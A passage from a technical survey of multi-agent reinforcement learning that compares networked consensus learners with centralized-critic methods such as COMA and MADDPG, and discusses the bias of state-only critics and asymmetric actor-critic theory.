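There is no proof that the policies converge. With enough rounds, the agents' targets approach the team's average. In the experiments, however, the actor-critic version of DNA-MARL used only five rounds and the Q-learning version only one. In each round, one randomly chosen pair of agents communicated. With N agents, a round multiplies the squared disagreement by (N − 2)/(N − 1) on average. After five rounds, 3 percent of it remains with three agents, 13 percent with four and 76 percent with 20. These settings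 therefore suit the small teams in the experiments, but larger teams would need more links or more rounds.

The messages can be short. For a 25-step episode, the five rounds take ten messages of 25 numbers each, or 250 numbers in total. But the agents need a common clock, because they average targets for the same time step.

### Returns compared with central and independent learners

Varela and colleagues tested DNA-MARL on three particle tasks and on a foraging task in which agents sometimes have to lift fruit together. Foragers saw only two squares in each direction. In cooperative navigation, each agent saw only the nearest agent and the nearest landmark. The table shows the best average returns over ten runs for the actor-critic version:

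| Task | Central critic | DNA-MARL | Averaging critics only | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Guarding a landmark | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
| Cooperative navigation | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
| Predator–prey | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

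DNA-MARL nearly matched the central critic in every task, and the difference was statistically significant only in the easiest foraging task. The adapted 2018 method, which averages both critics and models of the team's reward, did worse than independent learning in all three foraging tasks. This fits the argument that averaging critics can hurt learning when agents see different things.

The gaps in the particle tasks are harder to interpret. According to the published settings, DNA-MARL and the central critic used networks with memory in these tasks, while the other two methods did not. Memory helps in cooperative navigation, so it could explain part of the difference. All four methods had memory in the foraging tasks, so those results are more reliable. When Varela and colleagues switched parts of DNA-MARL on and off, averaging the targets significantly improved results in predator–prey,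 where only the predator that catches the prey gets a reward.

The Q-learning version was less successful. It beat independent learners in foraging but not in two of the three particle tasks, and performed about as well as they did in predator–prey. Its gains came from averaging the parameters. Averaging the targets made foraging worse, and Varela and colleagues suggest this may be because foragers using Q-learning do best when each collects what it can alone.

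### Imagined teammates

Bolliger and colleagues start from MADDPG, whose critics use all agents' observations in training. They instead give each agent a critic that takes only that agent's observation and the joint action. To estimate future values, the agent must also predict the others' next actions, so its policy network outputs an action for every agent, and the agent carries out only its own. The network is trained to choose actions for the others that maximise the agent's own critic's estimate, not to imitate what they actually do, so different agents may plan for incompatible joint actions. Bolliger and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between decentralization and cooperation.

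They tried to reduce it by connecting the critics in two ways. A hard update is an ordinary consensus step, while a soft update only penalises agents for differing from their neighbours. Neither has a convergence proof.

In cooperative navigation, MADDPG scored higher than the other methods with two and three agents. With four and five, all methods scored about the same, but MADDPG took longer. With ten, MADDPG and the hard update became unstable. The connected versions never outperformed the version without a network. Bolliger and colleagues inspected the agents' behaviour and found effective policies only for two and three agents, so the scores for larger teams are similar partly because every method failed to learn an effective policy.

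This experiment is a weak test of averaging under partial observability. Each agent saw the relative positions of all landmarks and agents, and all received the same reward, so they had little to learn from each other. They also barely averaged, since each kept 99.9 percent of its own parameters at every hard update. At that rate, three agents would need about 460 updates to halve an existing difference between their parameters. When they kept only 95 percent, learning slowed, and the hard update became unstable with three agents and failed to converge with more.

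The order of the inputs may contribute to this instability. Each agent's observation is from its own point of view, but the joint action lists all agents in a fixed order, so agent 1's own action comes first and agent 2's comes second. Averaging their critics therefore mixes the weights for "my action" with those for "my teammate's action". Putting each agent's own action first would be a simple test of this explanation.

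The messages are also large. A critic with five hidden layers of 256 units has about 270,000 parameters, so three fully connected agents send about 1.6 million numbers per exchange. The agents must still see everyone's actions during training, an assumption carried over from the algorithms with a visible state.

### The same four methods on the spreading process

One objection to all four methods is that their assumptions may be as demanding as the assumption that every agent sees the global state. For the line of eight agents in the spreading process, for example, sending every agent the full state takes only 112 bits per step.

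Sharing beliefs would take far more communication. A belief has one entry for each of the 65,536 global states, so sending one in both directions over all seven links takes 917,504 numbers per step. Varela and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier belief-sharing method, which scales exponentially. Belief sharing also requires the global state to change slowly, which becomes harder to satisfy as the team grows. Even if each of the line's 16 variables changed only once in 100 steps on average, the global state would change in about 15 percent of steps. The agents also know their own states exactly, which violates the condition that no observation may rule out a state. Belief sharing is better suited to one hidden object that every agent sees poorly, like the ball on the pistons.

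DG-MAPPO would need seven rounds, or 98 vectors per step, for information to travel from one end of the line to the other. With one round, it would need 14 vectors per step, and the agents would in effect learn a localized policy. One round should be enough here, because warnings from further away have little or no value.

Averaging parameters seems to fit this network well, since all agents follow the same rules and only the two at the ends have fewer neighbours. Averaging the targets would mostly add noise, because no agent's protection affects another's reward. But after training, each agent would act only on its own state, so it could learn how often the spread arrives but not know when it has just reached a neighbour. If each agent sent each neighbour one bit per step to indicate whether the spread had reached the sender, the whole line would need only 14 bits per step.

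## Training with the global state, acting without it

Agents that learn over a network have to exchange data such as critics or value targets during training. Centralized training for decentralized execution can avoid this exchange if the agents train in a simulator, because the simulator already has every agent's state in memory.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to 1950s research on teams, which derived a solution for the whole team and then gave each member its part. The idea still has no formal definition, but Amato includes any method whose training uses information or coordination that the agents will lack when they act, such as each other's policies.

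### COMA: one critic for the whole team

One of the first methods of this kind was COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). Each agent controls one unit in a StarCraft battle and sees only as far as a ranged unit can shoot. Its policy is a neural network with a memory, which takes the agent's own history hᵢ of observations and actions. A single critic serves the whole team. Training repeats these steps:

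1. The agents fight battles with their current policies, while the training program records the global state s, the joint action a and the team's reward at every step.
2. The critic learns from these records to predict Q(s, a), the team's discounted reward after joint action a in state s.
3. For each agent i, the critic evaluates every action that the agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ held fixed.
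4. The program calculates the agent's advantage: Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ).
5. It changes the policies in the direction E[ Σᵢ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) · Aᵢ ].

The 2018 networked actor-critic uses the same advantage, except that its policies depend on s instead of hᵢ. Since only agent i's action varies, the advantage measures what that agent contributed. An older method, difference rewards, gets a similar measure by rerunning the simulation with a default action for one agent. Researchers cannot do this in StarCraft because they cannot reset the game to an arbitrary state. COMA only needs access to the simulator's state.

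The critic receives the position, type and shield of every unit on the map, and the health and weapon cooldown of the team's own units. It also receives the local observation of the agent being evaluated and the actions of the other agents. It has one output for each of the evaluated agent's actions, so with five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs. A network with one output per joint action would need 100,000.

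After training, the agents keep only their policies. They no longer need the critic, the global state or each other's actions, and they send no messages.

### MADDPG: a critic for each agent

Lowe and colleagues developed MADDPG at about the same time. Each agent i has its own critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x contains all agents' observations and, if available, other information about the state. Separate critics let agents have different or even opposing rewards, as predators and prey do. In cooperative navigation with three agents, each critic takes 54 observed numbers and three actions as input, while each policy takes 18 numbers.

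The policies are deterministic, so each observation leads to one action, aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ). The learner shifts this action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

∇J = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) ]

The first gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters, and the second is with respect to agent i's action, at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ). The critic learns from stored steps to match the target

y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, μ₁(o₁′), …, μ_N(o_N′))

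where x′ and the oⱼ′ are the next observations, and slowly updated copies of the networks supply Qᵢ and the policies. Calculating the target therefore takes every agent's policy as well as its observation. Lowe and colleagues also let agents learn models of each other's policies from observed actions. In the speaker–listener task, agents with these models succeeded as often as agents with the true policies, although the models were inaccurate.

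When agents learn independently and a teammate changes its policy, an agent's actions start to have different effects and its old experience becomes misleading. Giving the critic everyone's actions solves this problem, because the probabilities of the next state given those actions don't depend on anyone's policy. In the speaker–listener task, MADDPG, which uses such a critic, reached the target 84 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for DDPG agents, which learn independently.

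The critic's input grows with the number of agents. Lowe and colleagues suggest limiting it to agents in a certain neighbourhood, and Qu and colleagues' truncated critics do this.

### What a simulator cannot supply

Central training is easiest to justify when a good simulator exists. The training algorithm can read the global state from the simulator's memory without using bandwidth or adding delay, and the critic's size doesn't affect the agents after training because they act without it.

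Agents that learn in the field still have to gather the data. Suppose a central trainer sits at one end of the eight-agent line in the spreading process, and each agent reports its two-bit state and one-bit action at every step. The reports cross 0 + 1 + … + 7 = 28 links in total, so they take 84 bits per step, compared with 112 bits to tell every agent every state. But the reports can arrive late, unlike a warning about the spread, so the agents could store a day's records and upload them at night. Amato notes that if no central training phase is possible, the agents have to learn from their own interactions without prior coordination.

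Central training also cannot give an agent information it lacks when it acts. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two agents that each see a random bit and have to guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both are right, loses 10 if both are wrong, and otherwise gets 0. A critic that sees both bits can predict the reward for every pair of guesses, yet the team earns 0 on average whatever policies it learns. If each agent sent its bit to the other, they would earn 10 every time.

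The StarCraft battles give an idea of how much limited sight hurts performance. Foerster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that makes units advance and concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time. In battles between teams of five marines, the rule won 98 percent with a full view of the map and 66 percent with the restricted view. The restriction also removed a command that automatically moves a unit into range before it fires, which accounts for part of the drop.

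### Comparing critics with and without the state

Foerster and colleagues also tested how much the critic gains from central information. In both versions below, the critic predicts a single value, and its temporal-difference error drives the policy updates. The local critic takes the agent's own observations and the central critic takes the global state. Each method had 35 training runs, with 200 test battles after every 100 training episodes. The table shows final win rates in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

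| Team | Local critic | Central critic | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 47 ± 3 | 83 ± 3 | 87 ± 3 |
| 5 marines | 63 ± 2 | 67 ± 5 | 81 ± 5 |
| 5 wraiths | 18 ± 5 | 65 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 ± 9 | 36 ± 6 | 47 ± 5 |

The central critic led to more wins in all four scenarios, though the difference is clear only in the three-marine and five-wraith scenarios. COMA did better still, and its separate baseline for each agent raised the win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points over an otherwise similar method with a common baseline. In the last scenario, however, the hand-written rule with the same restricted view won 63 percent of battles, more than any of the learned policies on average.

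The two critics differ in architecture as well as inputs. The local critic shares most of its layers, including the memory, with the policy network, while the central critic is a separate network without memory. Foerster and colleagues note that sharing layers could be expected to speed up learning, so they attribute the central critic's advantage to more accurate values. But sharing layers can also make the two tasks interfere, so a local critic with its own network would have been a cleaner comparison. The wraith result also depends on what the critic predicts, since local critics that predict a separate value for each action won 57 percent of those battles.

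In theory, pooling the agents' information in one critic should not lead to better policies. Lyu and colleagues prove that, once both critics are accurate, a critic given all agents' histories produces the same average update to each agent's policy as a critic given only that agent's history. The policy can't respond to its teammates' histories, so their effects average out.

For example, suppose two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first. If only one does, they lose 30 when the other chooses the second and get nothing when the other chooses the third. While both choose at random, the first action earns (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3 on average, so both learn to avoid it. A central critic can represent the reward of 11 exactly, but each agent's update still follows the average. In 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on a worse pair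 of actions, while a controller that chose both actions together found the best pair. So if central critics help, it is probably because they are easier to learn.

### Why the state alone can be misleading

This equivalence holds for critics that use histories. A critic that uses only the state can cause policy updates in the wrong direction, because the state doesn't include what the agents have learned about the environment. Two histories can imply the same probability distribution over states and still lead an agent to act differently later. The histories' true values can then differ, but averaging a state-only critic over the possible states gives both the same value.

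Lyu and colleagues calculate the error for a version of the tiger problem in which each step of listening gives the team a reward of −2. Both agents listen twice, and then each opens the door that seems safer. This policy's average return from the start is −16.175, but a state-only critic estimates it at −18.175. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the state doesn't show how often the agents have already listened. Since two thirds of their actions are listening, the critic predicts three steps of listening instead of two.

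Such an error would be harmless if it affected all actions equally, but it can reverse the choice between two actions, as a smaller example that is not from the paper shows. A reward of 1 is behind one of two doors. An agent can guess immediately and earn 0.5 on average, or it can first look behind the doors, which reduces its reward by 0.2, and then open the right one and earn 0.8 in total.

Suppose the agent currently looks first in a third of episodes. In 300 episodes, it looks 100 times, guesses correctly 100 times, guesses wrongly 100 times, and opens the right door 100 times after looking. Of its 400 actions, a quarter are looks, half open the right door and a quarter open the wrong one. A critic that sees only where the prize is cannot distinguish an agent that has looked from one that hasn't. With one-step temporal-difference learning, it therefore values every situation by this overall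 mixture:

V = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (V − 0.2), so V = 0.6

Looking then has an estimated value of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for guessing. The agent learns to look less often, which lowers the estimate further, until it always guesses. The critic's estimate is higher for looking than for guessing only if the agent already looks in more than two thirds of episodes.

A critic that learns from longer stretches of actual rewards makes a smaller error here, because those stretches include the prize that looking leads to. COMA's critic uses a mixture of short and long stretches. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, but they treat the joint policy as a function of the state. Lyu and colleagues object that the proof holds only if the agents can observe the state.

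The bias disappears if the state determines each agent's observation and the policies use only the latest observation, because the state then fixes the probability of every action. It should also be small when agents see nearly everything that matters. Lyu and colleagues give this as the reason MADDPG works well in the particle environments. They found that state-only critics did best in most of the StarCraft scenarios they tested, where distant units rarely affect what an agent should do. Tests on popular benchmarks such as these can therefore miss the bias.

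### Adding the history

The remedy is to give the critic both the agents' joint history h and the state. For any history, the average of its values over the states that are possible at that point is exactly the value of the history:

Q(h, a) = E[ Q(h, s, a) | h ]

In the prize example, the critic's input now includes whether the agent has looked, and the critic correctly assigns looking a value of 0.8. For an agent that hasn't looked, opening the left door has a value of 1 or 0, depending on where the prize is, which averages to 0.5.

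However, individual updates become noisier, because they use 1 or 0 instead of 0.5. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with accurate critics, policy updates vary at least as much when the critic uses all agents' histories as when it uses only the agent's own, and that adding the state never reduces this variation. The noise can lead to worse policies. In the tiger problem, agents whose critic used all histories learned to open an agreed door without listening, and did worse than agents with local critics.

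But accurate critics are hard to learn, and access to the state makes learning them easier. In experiments with 20 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that critics given both history and state did about as well as the others on most tasks and usually better on complicated or less observable ones. In a version of predator–prey, these critics had a clear advantage late in training. Lyu and colleagues recommend using them by default for an unfamiliar task, and using local critics where central training is difficult or impossible.

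### When extra information helps

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains one way the state can speed up learning. It studies a single agent with a limited memory z, such as its last few observations. Different histories can produce the same z even though they point to different states, a problem called aliasing. For example, a predator that remembers only the current frame has the same memory whether its teammate is coasting or standing still.

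A critic that uses only z then tends towards wrong values, however much data it gets, because temporal-difference learning needs an input that contains everything relevant to what happens next. The agent's memory z meets this requirement only when combined with the state. Lambrechts and colleagues derive upper bounds on the learning error for linear critics with and without the state, and the error terms caused by aliasing disappear when the critic has the state. These terms depend on how much information about the state is in the agent's full history but missing from its memory, so the state should help most when the memory is poor. But a smaller upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee faster learning in every problem.

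The critic may not need the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic can use the agent's history and any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy updates. The proof uses the same averaging as above, with the signal in place of the state. The signal could be one extra sensor, or the action that an expert who sees the whole state would choose. The expert's action gives the critic useful information, but the agent doesn't learn to imitate actions that make sense only for someone who sees the state.

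An additional signal never increases the average uncertainty about future rewards, so it can give the critic less noisy targets to learn from. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' finding that the state makes policy updates noisier, because that finding concerns using the critic rather than training it. Ebi and colleagues note that a signal doesn't necessarily make the values easier to learn. They propose two tests for choosing signals. The first checks before training whether a signal is statistically related to what the critic is trained to predict, and the second measures afterwards how much the signal improved the predictions. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state.

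These results are for single agents, but the averaging argument also applies to one member of a team while the others' policies stay fixed. Applying it this way could reduce the data that agents have to collect when they train in the field. In the spreading process, for example, agents can omit y from their reports to the trainer, as they can from their messages to each other, and can also omit their actions, which affect only y. On the eight-agent line, this cuts each report from three bits to one and the total from 84 bits per step to 28. Each agent would keep its own y and actions to train its own critic, and the trainer would send back the others' x values, in bulk if necessary.
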